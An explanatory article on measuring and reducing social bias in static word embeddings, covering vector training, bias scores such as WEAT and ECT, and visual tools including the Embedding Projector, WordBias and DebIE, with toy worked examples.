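# Visual tools for inspecting and modifying bias in word embeddings

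## Word vectors, bias directions and two-dimensional views

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, a list of usually 50 to 300 numbers. A computer learns the table from a large collection of text, using the words that appear near each word, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Developers use the vectors to represent word meanings in search engines, document classifiers and other language software. The vectors also capture stereotypes. In widely used embeddings, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", while "captain" is closer to "he". In this field, bias means a stereotypical association between words for a social group and other words.

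People can't spot a stereotype by reading the hundreds of numbers in a word vector, so since 2016 researchers have built visual tools that draw the vectors on a screen. A few of these tools also let users change the vectors and see the effect. How far to trust the pictures depends largely on geometry: what "close" means for two words, what removing gender from a vector means, and what is lost when a program reduces hundreds of dimensions to two.

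The language models behind today's chatbots compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, based on the surrounding sentence. Older tables that give each word one fixed vector are still in use. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, recommend them for settings with few resources, software that must run with little computing power, and interpretability research. They also retrained the popular GloVe vectors on newer text, partly because the 2014 edition had no entry for "covid".

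### From text to vectors

The word2vec programs, which a team at Google introduced in 2013, learn word vectors by predicting words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. The continuous bag-of-words version averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap to predict the missing word. The skip-gram version uses one word to predict the words around it. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right answer more probable next time.

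Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out the mathematics of skip-gram. Each word gets two vectors, v for its appearances as the central word and u for its appearances as a neighbour. The probability of finding word o near word c is

p(o | c) = exp(u(o) · v(c)) / Σ exp(u(w) · v(c))

The dot is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the neighbours in the actual text as probable as possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 to ten million words, the sum takes far too long to compute, so the paper uses negative sampling instead. For each true pair of neighbours, the program draws between 2 and 20 random words, depending on the amount of text. It then raises the dot product for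 the true pair and lowers it for the pairs formed with the random words.

Two words with the same neighbours have to produce the same predictions, which forces their vectors together. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) calls this effect convergence and attributes the vectors' semantic information to it.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first tally over the whole text how often each word turns up near each other word. They argue that ratios of the resulting probabilities separate meanings better than the probabilities themselves. In a text of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which do not help to tell ice from steam, the ratios came out close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). Training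 then minimises

J = Σ f(X) · (w(i) · c(j) + b(i) + d(j) − log X)²

where X is the number of times word j occurs near word i, w(i) is the vector of word i, c(j) is the vector of j as a context word, and b and d are numerical offsets, one per word, that have nothing to do with social bias. The weight f is 0 for pairs that never meet and grows with the count until it levels off at 1, from 100 co-occurrences upwards, so that very common pairs do not swamp the rest. The logarithm is the important part. It turns a ratio of counts into a difference of vectors, and so a contrast in how people use two words becomes a direction in the space. What holds for ice and steam holds for "he" and "she" as well.

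Both methods give each spelling a single vector, however many meanings it has. *Teaching AI when to care about gender* (Powell, Sentz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "bank", whose single vector represents neither the financial institution nor the side of a river very well.

### Closeness and stereotypes

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

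cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a. The value does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A toy embedding with four words and three numbers per word is enough to see how this works:

- he = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- she = (−0.8, 0.6, 0)
- engineer = (0.3, 0.4, 0.866)
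- nurse = (−0.4, 0.3, 0.866)

All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product. For "engineer" and "he" it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. For "engineer" and "she" the two terms cancel, so the cosine is 0. "Nurse" has a cosine of −0.14 with "he" and 0.50 with "she".

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that a word like "nurse" may be close to "woman" without bias, since all three of "nurse", "woman" and "man" refer to humans, but that a difference between its distances to "woman" and "man" signals bias. Their study, which did much to start this line of research, examined word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles. They projected occupation words onto the line from "he" to "she" and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female end and "maestro", "skipper"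 and "protege" at the male end.

Word vectors can capture gender associations that simple counting would miss. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse" because writers mention what they find unusual, so a simple count would make "nurse" a male word. Word vectors are based on all of a word's contexts, and they place "nurse" on the female side.

To check whether the geometry matched human stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten American crowd workers to rate each occupation. The ratings correlated moderately (0.51) with the occupations' positions on the he–she line. The team also generated 150 analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y". At least half of the raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them.

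Psychologists had measured such associations in people for years with the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast someone pairs, for example, female names with family words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the test to GloVe vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They reproduced every human bias they looked for, from the harmless preference for flowers over insects to the association of women with family and men with careers. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), the published article, concludes that text contains recoverable imprints of historic biases.

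The 2016 draft reports that, across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in that job in the United States. The same numbers reflect both fact and prejudice, which complicates any attempt to remove bias. The draft concludes that no purely algorithmic procedure can separate the two, because identifying which regularities do harm requires knowledge of a society.

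### Concept directions and Linear Projection

A concept direction is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) along which a concept such as gender varies. To find one, a user supplies seed words for two groups, for instance "he, him, man" and "she, her, woman". The program averages the vectors of each group to get m and f, and normalises the difference:

v = (m − f) / |m − f|

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, used this method with ten common male and ten common female first names as seed words. Averaging helps because single pairs are unreliable. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. Other methods start from the differences within word pairs or from a trained classifier, and give somewhat different directions. Dev and Phillips compared their direction from names with one from gendered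 word pairs and got a dot product of 0.809. They call this a good approximation, and it is high for 300-dimensional vectors. But the angle between the two directions is still about 36 degrees, so removing one leaves more than half the length of the other.

With v in hand, the simplest remedy is Linear Projection, from the same paper. It subtracts from every vector x its component along v:

x' = x − (v · x) v

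The dot product v · x is how far x extends along the concept direction v. Multiplying v by that distance gives the part of x that lies along v, and the subtraction removes this part. The rule applies to the whole vocabulary, including the seed words, whereas the older Hard Debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues treats words with a gendered definition separately. Debiasing is the general term for changing vectors to reduce a measured bias. It does not imply that all bias is gone, and group information that can still be recovered is called residual bias.

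In the toy embedding, "he" minus "she" is (1.6, 0, 0), so v is (1, 0, 0), the first axis. Linear Projection sets the first number of every vector to zero.

| Word | Cosine with "he" before | Cosine with "she" before | Vector after | Cosine with both after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.48 | 0 | (0, 0.4, 0.866) | 0.42 |
| nurse | −0.14 | 0.50 | (0, 0.3, 0.866) | 0.33 |
| he | 1 | −0.28 | (0, 0.6, 0) | 1 |
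| she | −0.28 | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0) | 1 |

"Engineer" is now equally close to "he" and "she", and so is "nurse". But "he" and "she" have also become the same vector, as the bottom two rows show. Software that reads only these numbers can no longer tell the pronouns apart, even though the difference between them was harmless. Dev and Phillips expect nearly this outcome in real embeddings for pairs with few other senses, such as "he" and "she" or "him" and "her". "Man" and "woman" should stay further apart, because "man" has extra uses that "woman" lacks. The cosine between "engineer" and "nurse" also rises from 0.75 to above 0.99, since gender was most of what separated them in this tiny space. Real vectors have hundreds of other dimensions to keep two professions distinct, so this effect should be much smaller there.

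### WEAT and ECT

One cosine for one pair of words proves little, and researchers have devised scores that pool many words. The most common is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues built on the model of the psychological test. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y (say male and female names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say career and family words). For each target word w it computes

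s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

and then compares the two target sets:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The effect size runs from −2 to 2. A score near 2 means the words in X associate with A and those in Y with B, with almost no overlap between the two sets. A score near −2 means the reverse, and 0 means no measured difference. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for male and female names against career and family words. To check against chance, they also computed how often a random reshuffling of the target words would give a larger gap.

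Because WEAT divides by the standard deviation, its effect size measures how cleanly two groups separate relative to the spread of the individual words, not how strong the associations are. In the toy example, with "he" and "she" as the targets and "engineer" and "nurse" as the attributes, s is 0.62 for "he" and −0.50 for "she". The gap is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the effect size is 2, the maximum. If both associations were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 2. Some descriptions omit the division. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives the undivided sum as the effect size. Anyone comparing scores from two tools has to check which quantity each one reports.

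Dev and Phillips's Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) works with rankings. It averages the male words into m and the female words into f, and computes the cosine of each average with every word in a list, usually occupations. It then ranks the list twice, once by closeness to m and once by closeness to f, and correlates the rankings. Without ties, the formula is

ECT = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words in the list and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Here a high score is good news. At 1, both averages rank the words in the same order; at −1, the orders are opposite. In the toy embedding "he" ranks "engineer" first and "she" ranks "nurse" first, so ECT is −1. After Linear Projection both rank "engineer" first, and ECT is 1. Because only order counts, ECT would also be 1 if every occupation were closer to men than to women by the same margin.

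Dev and Phillips applied both tests to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, before and after Linear Projection. They tried one direction derived from gendered word pairs and another derived from names.

| Test | Original vectors | Word-pair direction removed | Name direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECT, groups defined by word pairs | 0.798 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| ECT, groups defined by names | 0.832 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
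| WEAT, career and family | 1.623 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| Accuracy on standard analogies | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

The bias almost disappears when measured with ECT, but three quarters of it remains when measured with WEAT. Part of the reason may be that the gap and the spread in WEAT can shrink together. ECT also overstates the method's success. When a program removes the normalised difference of two group averages, the averages become identical, as "he" and "she" did above, so they must rank every list the same way. The score of 0.999 for names was therefore almost guaranteed. The scores of 0.935 and 0.943 are better evidence because their test words differ from the seed words.

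This is why careful researchers keep seed words separate from evaluation words, which a tool shows or scores to reveal the effect of a change but does not use to compute it. For race, Dev and Phillips used half of their European-American and African-American names to find the direction and the other half for WEAT with pleasant and unpleasant words, averaging over three splits. The WEAT score fell from 1.803 to 0.425, a larger drop than any in the gender experiment.

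### Flattening the space

Every tool that draws an embedding on a screen has to reduce it to two dimensions, which discards nearly all of it. The result is a projected view, and there are several ways to produce one.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the plotted words spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and uses the two as axes. It is linear, so equal differences between vectors remain equal in the picture. In a well-known example from the word2vec paper that introduced negative sampling, a PCA view of 1000-dimensional vectors shows roughly parallel lines from countries to their capitals, although the training data did not label capitals. PCA loses the least variation of any linear view. But it ranks directions only by spread, and a socially important contrast may account for little of the spread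 among the plotted words. In the toy embedding, the first axis holds about 65 per cent of the variance, so PCA would show the gap between "he" and "she", but adding enough words that differ in other respects could remove that gap from the picture. Because PCA axes also depend on the data, recomputing the view after a change produces new axes, which may account for part of a word's apparent movement.

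t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up straight lines in order to preserve neighbourhoods. It converts distances in the full space into probabilities that two words are neighbours, then shifts points around the plane until the neighbourhoods there match as well as possible. Clusters come out clearly. The axes, however, have no meaning, the gaps between clusters are unreliable, and a concept direction that is straight in the full space may bend or break up on the screen. Rathore, Dev and colleagues, in *VERB*, a visual debiasing tool, chose PCA over t-SNE on these grounds: debiasing is a geometric operation, and a nonlinear view might add distortions that are not in the data.

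The third option is to choose an axis deliberately. The program places each word horizontally by v · x, its position along the concept direction, and uses another direction for the vertical axis. VERB uses the direction of greatest remaining spread, while Bolukbasi and colleagues used a learned direction that separates gendered words such as "queen" from words that ought to be neutral. Horizontal positions are exact, which makes this view the best of the three for inspecting a bias that the user already suspects. It does not help find a bias that nobody has thought of, and any weakness in the seed words used to compute v also affects the view. Words that appear close together may also be far apart in the dimensions that the view leaves out.

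The toy words show that a two-dimensional view can hide bias. If we plot only the second and third numbers of the original vectors, "he" and "she" both fall at (0.6, 0), "engineer" at (0.4, 0.866) and "nurse" at (0.3, 0.866). Each occupation is equally far from both pronouns, so the plot looks neutral, even though the cosine of "engineer" is 0.48 with "he" and 0 with "she". Linear Projection doesn't change the two plotted numbers, so the plot looks the same after debiasing. A reader therefore has to check the full vectors to tell whether the embedding has been debiased.

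A tool can let users work with those numbers in three ways. It can display the vectors, as a plot or a list of nearest neighbours, and leave the viewer to judge them. It can audit them by computing a score, such as WEAT, ECT or just the 0.48 and 0 for "engineer", for word sets that the user picks. Or it can modify them. The main distinction Rathore and colleagues draw is between passive tools, which only let a user inspect an embedding, and active tools, which also let a user change it. Displaying and auditing leave the table unchanged, but a tool that modifies the vectors replaces the old entry for "engineer" with (0, 0.4, 0.866), and any software that loads the table afterwards uses the new numbers.

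## Tools that only display or audit: the Embedding Projector, an analogy explorer and WordBias

Google released the Embedding Projector in December 2016, as a website and as part of TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems. The program displays any table of vectors, whether they stand for words, songs or images. It has no features specific to bias, but a user can see where "engineer" lies between "he" and "she".

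### The Embedding Projector

Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) based the *Embedding Projector* on informal interviews with engineers and researchers at Google, who wanted to check a point's nearest neighbours, see the overall layout and its clusters, and find meaningful directions, such as the one from "man" to "woman". The team knew of no existing tool for finding directions.

The main window shows the words as points that the user can rotate, zoom and filter. The PCA view computes the ten directions of greatest spread, and menus let the user plot any two or three of them. A gender contrast that ranks seventh can therefore be plotted, but the user has to try the combinations and recognise it, because the axes have no names. Smilkov (2016), in *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector*, recommends the t-SNE view for checking that similar items appear close together.

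The custom view is the best one for questions about bias because the user chooses the axis. To place occupations between "he" and "she", a user would load the vectors, pick the custom view and type a search term for each end of the axis. The program finds all the words that match each term and uses them as seed words for a concept direction, which becomes the axis. In the toy embedding, "engineer" would be 0.3 to the "he" side of the centre and "nurse" 0.4 to the "she" side. A real vocabulary crowds the plot, so the user would also search for the occupations and press a button to isolate them.

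The search terms can be regular expressions, which are patterns that specify exactly which strings match. They need some care because a loose pattern for "he" also matches "the", "where" and "she", and matching "she" would mix the two groups. A strict pattern can match only "he", "him" and "man".

Clicking on a word lists its nearest neighbours and their distances in the full space, so the list is right even where the picture distorts those distances. Google uses the tool in a machine-learning course, with 10,000 word2vec vectors, and warns that flattening them to three dimensions can be misleading because true neighbours may end up far apart. For example, most of the nearest neighbours of "orange" are colours, but "juice" is 14th in the list and "peel" is 18th. In the picture, "orange" is not among the words closest to "juice".

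A list of neighbours is easy to overinterpret. TensorFlow's official tutorial, *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard*, trains a small network to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones, then looks up two directors. It finds Hitchcock near "nightmare" and Wes Anderson near "heart", and attributes this to Hitchcock's reputation for suspense and Anderson's heartwarming style. This explanation may be right, but the tutorial does not test it, and the network learned its vectors, of only 16 numbers each, in a single pass over the data and solely to tell good reviews from bad. Naming a cause for "nurse" appearing next to "she" is similarly speculative without a test.

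Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *WordBias*, name three limits of the Embedding Projector for studying bias. It computes no bias score, it shows at most two types of bias at once, and its custom view allows only one word per group, such as "he" for men. The missing score is the most serious limit, because a user can see that "nurse" lies further towards "she" than "engineer" does, but has no figure to report or compare with another embedding, and no test of whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. The single-word limit seems overstated, because Smilkov and colleagues describe averaging all the words that match a pattern, which can be several.

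As the toy embedding showed, a neutral-looking plot doesn't rule out bias.

Newer display tools mainly improve speed and ease of use. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents an open-source program that can draw millions of points in real time and link them to other data. Its demonstration plots 196,630 wine reviews, which a user can filter by country and rating. The program is meant to spare people tedious data preparation, not to measure social bias.

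### Do named axes help?

In *Interactive Analysis of Word Vector Embeddings*, Heimerl and Gleicher (2018) surveyed 111 papers and identified seven standard tasks. One was placing words on an axis between two opposite concepts, for example to look for gender bias. When they plotted the 10 to 20 nearest neighbours of a chosen word in two dimensions, they could not tell how much of the layout was noise, so they instead placed the neighbours along a single line by their true distance from that word.

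Parallax, a tool developed at Uber, lets the user define each axis of a plot with a formula. Molino, Wang and Zhang (2019) used the average of "he" and "him" for one axis and the average of "she" and "her" for the other, and placed each occupation by its cosine with both. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text, "nurse", "dancer" and "maid" were closer to the female axis, and "boss", "captain" and "commander" were closer to the male one. The tool can also draw a line from a word's position in one embedding to its position in another. In one comparison, "chef" and "doctor" were closer to the male axis in vectors trained on tweets than in those from Wikipedia. Molino and colleagues caution that it takes a statistical test to tell whether such shifts are significant.

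They also tested whether named axes help people answer questions. Twelve data scientists and machine-learning researchers saw word pairs such as "google" and "microsoft" or "nerd" and "geek", and had to find five words related to both or clearly belonging to one. Two computational linguists supplied the reference answers. For half of the questions, the screen showed random numbers instead of words, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

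Participants were more accurate with named axes than with t-SNE, even when they could read the words only in the t-SNE plot. Nine of the twelve preferred the named axes. None of the pairs involved a social group, and t-SNE is a weak baseline for questions about a direction. Still, the result is decent evidence that people can use a two-dimensional picture to answer a question if the axes match the question.

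### An explorer for analogies

Gender is one of many relations that pairs of words share. "King" is to "queen" as "uncle" is to "aunt", and the difference between the two vectors is roughly the same in both pairs. *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings* (Liu, Bremer and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that draws such relations without the usual distortions. Two of its developers, Vivek Srikumar and Bei Wang, later worked on VERB.

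Ordinary PCA ignores which words form a pair, so its axes may have little to do with the analogy. When Liu and colleagues plotted singular and plural nouns, PCA separated the words by topic, because a word for an animal differs more from a word for a fruit than from its own plural. t-SNE is no better, because it doesn't keep parallel lines parallel.

Unlike PCA, the tool takes into account which side of the analogy each word belongs to. It uses a linear support vector machine, a standard classification method, to find the flat boundary that best separates the two sides, such as male and female words. The direction perpendicular to this boundary becomes the horizontal axis.

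The vertical axis has to spread the pairs out while keeping the two words of each pair at about the same height. One option is to apply PCA to the words of one side only. The other is to find the vector w that minimises

Σ (d − w · v)² + λ|w|²

where v is the difference between the vectors of two words. If the two words form a pair, the target d is 0, which pushes them to the same height. If they are on the same side of the analogy, d is their distance in the full space, which stops all the words from collapsing into a heap. The last term keeps w from growing too large, with the number λ setting how strongly. The program then makes w perpendicular to the horizontal axis.

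With these axes, the singular and plural nouns separated cleanly, and the lines between the words of each pair were roughly parallel. In the version with PCA on one side, the animals and the fruits also remained visible as groups.

This method is flexible enough to show a pattern where none exists. A typical plot has about 30 pairs, or 60 words, in 300 dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate almost any 60 points however they are labeled. A clean split between male and female words therefore proves nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues added a test in which the tool takes many sets of random word pairs, projects them in the same way and adds up the angles between their lines. If the total for the real pairs is clearly smaller than the totals for the random ones, the pattern is probably real. Singular and plural nouns passed, and countries and their capitals stood out more clearly than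 adjectives and their opposites. They admit that random pairs are easy to beat, and suggest a harder test that draws the comparison pairs from two randomly chosen categories of words.

The tool also shows a histogram of the angles in the full embedding space. Pairs of a country and its nationality looked almost parallel under PCA, but most of the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) between their directions were 0.3 to 0.5, which correspond to angles of about 45 to 60 degrees. A language researcher who used the tool was surprised to find many such cases. If gender pairs diverge in a similar way, a plot with parallel lines will make gender look more like a single direction than it is, and removing one direction will leave a good deal of gender information behind.

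The tool's clearest result on bias comes from ranking words along any direction the user defines and listing those at the two extremes. Among the 10,000 most frequent words, the 20 at each end of the male–female direction included male and female names and stereotypically gendered jobs. Because the user did not have to supply a list of occupations first, this kind of ranking can reveal associations that nobody thought to check.

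In *Latent Space Cartography*, Liu, Jun and colleagues (2019) did something similar with a plot. They defined a gender axis from family pairs such as "son" and "daughter", added a second axis at right angles to it, and selected regions of the plot with the mouse. The region around the female words contained "pink" as well as "mother", and the one around the male words contained "director", "mayor", "victory" and "hero". They also noticed that most of the vocabulary lay towards the male end and took this as another sign of bias in the training text. This is weaker evidence, because defining the axis with other pairs might shift its midpoint.

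For users who want t-SNE anyway, the analogy explorer colours each word by how well the plot preserves its true neighbours, and draws lines to those neighbours on request. All three language researchers who gave feedback on the final version found this feature very useful. The discussions also showed that researchers in the field often mistook a word misplaced by the t-SNE plot for an error in the embedding itself. A user could easily make the same mistake with an occupation that appears in a cluster of female names.

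A user of the analogy explorer can establish that a relation such as male–female is more consistent than chance, and see which words lie at its extremes. The user still has to judge whether an extreme word reflects a definition, as "mother" does, or a stereotype, as "pink" does.

### WordBias: one score per word and category

Some stereotypes concern combinations of traits, such as being Black, Muslim and male. Ghai and colleagues built WordBias to look for these biases, called intersectional biases, in word embeddings. They mention a well-known example from face recognition, where software performs worse for darker-skinned women than for either women or darker-skinned people in general.

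For each social category, the tool needs two lists of seed words, such as "he, son, his" and "she, daughter, hers". It averages the vectors in each list to get g1 and g2, and gives every word w the score

score(w) = cosine distance(w, g1) − cosine distance(w, g2)

The sign shows which group the word leans towards, and the size shows how strongly. In the toy embedding, with "he" for g1 and "she" for g2, "engineer" scores (1 − 0.48) − (1 − 0) = −0.48, so it leans male. "Nurse" scores 1.14 − 0.50 = 0.64 and leans female.

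WordBias comes with five categories: gender (male or female), religion (Islam or Christianity), race (Black or White), age (young or old) and economic status (rich or poor). Users can add others, such as political orientation, by typing in two lists of seed words.

Raw scores are hard to compare across categories, because a score of 0.3 may be extreme for race and ordinary for gender. The tool offers two ways to rescale them. Min-max normalisation stretches each category's scores to fill the range from −1 to 1. Percentile ranking replaces a word's score with its percentile rank among the words that lean the same way, so 0.8 means 80 per cent of those words have scores no stronger than that word's.

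The two can give very different impressions. Suppose only five words lean towards women, with the raw scores below, and the strongest male score is −0.300.

| Raw score | Min-max | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.2 |
| 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.4 |
| 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.8 |
| 0.300 | 1 | 1 |

The word with a raw score of 0.008 is practically neutral, but its percentile rank of 0.8 makes it look strongly female. Ghai and colleagues warn of this and advise users to try both scalings as well as the raw scores. The problem matters in practice because they report that a large majority of words in their embedding have small scores.

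### Parallel coordinates and brushing

WordBias plots the scores in parallel coordinates. Each category has its own vertical axis, with one group at the top and the other at the bottom. Each word is a line that crosses every axis at the word's score for that category. Hovering over "nuns", for example, highlights a line that passes close to the female, Christian, White, old and poor ends of the axes.

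Liu and colleagues had considered parallel coordinates a poor fit for word vectors because the individual numbers in a vector have no meaning of their own. WordBias avoids this problem by plotting bias scores, which do have meaning, instead of the raw numbers.

To find words linked to a combined group, the user drags the mouse over one end of each relevant axis, which is known as brushing. Brushing "male" and "Islam" leaves only the lines that pass through both selections, and a panel lists their words. Tens of thousands of lines would be unreadable, so a histogram lets the user restrict the display to words within a range of scores. By default, the tool shows a small set of words that score highly on average across all categories.

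### The argument against projection

Ghai and colleagues chose parallel coordinates because they hold that a tool in such a sensitive domain must depict each word's biases accurately. They rule out dimensionality reduction because it almost always loses information, which might inflate or deflate the real scores and mislead the user.

Suppose applying PCA to a table of bias scores gives a horizontal axis equal to 0.8 times the gender score plus 0.6 times the economic score. "Dancer", with a gender score of 0.5 and an economic score of 0, appears at 0.4. "Tenant", with a gender score of 0 and an economic score of 0.5, appears at 0.3. A viewer who reads the axis as gender bias will underestimate the bias in "dancer" and see bias in "tenant", which has no gender bias.

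This objection is sound for PCA and t-SNE, whose axes can mix several categories or have no meaning. It is weaker against a view whose horizontal axis is the bias in question, such as the one Rathore and colleagues use in VERB. Participants in the Parallax study did well with axes they could name.

Each axis in WordBias is also a projection onto one direction. The score of a word vector of length 1 equals its dot product with g2 − g1, once both averages have been scaled to length 1. In the toy embedding, that difference is (−1.6, 0, 0), and its dot product with "engineer" is −0.48, the same as the score above. WordBias shows all five scores without reducing them further to two coordinates, but the scores leave out most of what a 300-number vector contains.

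### What WordBias found in Google News vectors

Ghai and colleagues tried WordBias on Google's word2vec vectors, which were trained on news articles, keeping the 50,000 most frequent words in lower case. They describe an imaginary data scientist who checks the embedding before her company uses it for translation software. She finds that "storekeeper" and "luminaries" lean strongly male, and that "corrupt" and most of its synonyms lean both male and Black. Among occupations, "teacher", "nurse" and "dancer" lean female, while "farmer", "mechanic" and "physicist" lean male. When she displays a ready-made list of words about extremism and brushes "male" and "Islam", the tool returns words including "terrorist", "bomb" and "aggression".

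She then brushes combinations of groups across the whole vocabulary. The words below are in the top quarter for every group in the combination.

| Combined group | Some of the words found |
|---|---|
| Black, Muslim, male | gun, assassination, thugs, looted, dictators, hoodlums |
| Poor, female | eviction, brothels, witchcraft, abortion, homelessness |
| Poor, young, Black | disaster, hunger, uprising, rampage, evictions |
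| Young, Christian, male | career, brilliant, heroes, superb, fearless |
| Rich, old, White | attractive, castle, golfing, cordial, aristocratic |

The contrast between "thugs" and "heroes" is disturbing, and it fits what other studies have found about single categories. But the lists are weaker evidence than they look, because chance alone would produce enough words to fill them. If the categories were unrelated and the words split evenly between the two ends of each axis, one word in eight would be in the top quarter of the "Black" end, and likewise for "Muslim" and "male". One word in 512, or about 98 of the 50,000, would then meet all three conditions. The published lists contain 14 to 21 words each, and Ghai and colleagues describe them as some of the more striking associations. A fairer test would choose a list of violent words in advance and check whether it scores higher for Black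 Muslim men than random lists of words do.

The same problem affects their other examples, where they count any association with a percentile rank of at least 0.5 as significant. By definition, about half of all words reach that threshold on each axis, so the average word has two or three significant associations out of five. "Dictator", for example, is significantly associated with male, Muslim, Black, old and poor.

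The seed words may also create some of the overlap. The list for Islam includes "emir", "imam", "sultan", "sheik" and "ayatollah", which are mostly titles of powerful men, while the list for Christianity has more abstract words such as "baptism", "salvation" and "gospel". A word like "strongman" could end up in the Muslim and male group because it resembles "sultan", regardless of how the news articles described ordinary Muslims. The lists for rich and poor contain "expensive" and "cheap", which usually describe goods, not people. Ghai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to choose seed words. They suggest giving each candidate list its own axis and keeping the one that best matches the user's knowledge of the subject. This is practical, but it also makes it easy for users to keep the list that confirms what they already believed.

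### Two poles and combined groups

Every category in WordBias has exactly two ends, and any word with a nonzero score leans towards one of them. This can produce absurd results, such as labelling "asian" as White. The score only compares two distances, so a word far from both groups can still get a clear label because it is slightly closer to one. If "asian" had a cosine of 0.10 with the Black average and 0.20 with the White one, it would get the same score as a word with cosines of 0.60 and 0.70, and the display doesn't distinguish the two cases. For race, religion and other categories with more than two groups, users therefore need to check the separate cosines or the list of nearest neighbours before drawing any conclusion.

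The tool can also miss intersectional bias. Brushing two axes links a word to Black women only if the word leans strongly towards both "Black" and "female". Ghai and colleagues give "hair weaves" as an example of what this misses, because people associate them with Black women but not strongly with Black people or women in general. So an empty result does not show that the combined group is free of bias. Finding such cases would require measuring associations with the combined group directly, for example with seed words specific to Black women.

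### What five experts thought of it

Ghai and colleagues evaluated WordBias by interviewing five faculty members who had taught or published on algorithmic fairness or intersectionality. Two worked in computer science, two in sociology and one in a business school. In each 45- to 60-minute interview, the researchers demonstrated the tool's features on a case study and then asked for comments.

All five experts found the interface intuitive, although some felt overwhelmed and did not know where to start until they had a short introduction. One of the sociologists said that every new question normally meant running a program again, and that WordBias could shorten the wait. A computer scientist wanted to use it for teaching. Most of the experts asked for support for newer language models that compute a word's vector from its context, and suggested allowing more than two groups per category.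 One said that race and economic status may be correlated and that the scores should account for this.

These comments are good evidence that the tool is understandable and that specialists see a use for it. The study set no tasks with known answers, so it did not test whether people find real biases with the tool or avoid false ones. The Parallax study was the stronger test because it had reference answers and a comparison view, although it did not concern social bias.

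### Comparing embeddings before and after a change

These tools don't change vectors, so they can't show on their own whether a debiasing method would work. A user can still load an embedding before and after it has been debiased elsewhere and compare the two displays. In the Embedding Projector, this comparison has to use the neighbour lists or a custom axis defined the same way both times, because PCA would compute new axes for the changed vectors.

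In WordBias, whether an improvement is visible depends on the scaling. Suppose debiasing cuts every gender score to a tenth of its former value. Only the raw scores show the reduction. The percentile view doesn't change because the ranks stay the same, and the min-max view doesn't change because normalisation stretches the smaller scores back to the full range.

Even the raw scores can mislead if the same seed words are used to debias the embedding and to define the WordBias axis. After Linear Projection, every word would score exactly zero, for the same reason that ECT was near 1 in the earlier experiment. The user therefore has to define the axis with different words.

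## DebIE: changing the vectors first and plotting the result afterwards

DebIE measures bias in an embedding and can change the vectors to reduce it. Friedrich and colleagues at the University of Mannheim released it in 2021 as a web application, a desktop program, a command-line tool and an interface for other software. The web version takes the user through five steps: choose an embedding, specify the bias, measure it, debias the vectors and measure again. It shows the plots in the fourth step, after changing the vectors.

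### Specifying a bias

The user first picks one of three built-in embeddings or uploads another. The built-in ones come from word2vec, GloVe and fastText (a method that also learns from parts of words), and each covers the 200,000 most frequent words.

In the second step, the user supplies lists of words. An explicit bias specification describes a particular stereotype with two lists of target words and two lists of attribute words. For gender, the targets could be "man, father" and "woman, girl", and the attributes could be career words such as "programmer" and family words such as "homemaker". An implicit bias specification has only the two target lists. The user can test whether the two groups are distinguishable at all, without assuming what people associate with men or women.

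WEAT needs all four lists, but both of DebIE's debiasing methods use only the targets, so the choice of targets determines what the methods remove. This can mislead users of the ready-made specifications, which come from the original WEAT study. In one gender specification, the targets are male and female names. In another, the targets are science words and art words, and the male and female words are the attributes. A user who picks the second one to remove gender will mainly reduce the difference between science and art words, such as "physics" and "poetry", rather than the difference between male and female words.

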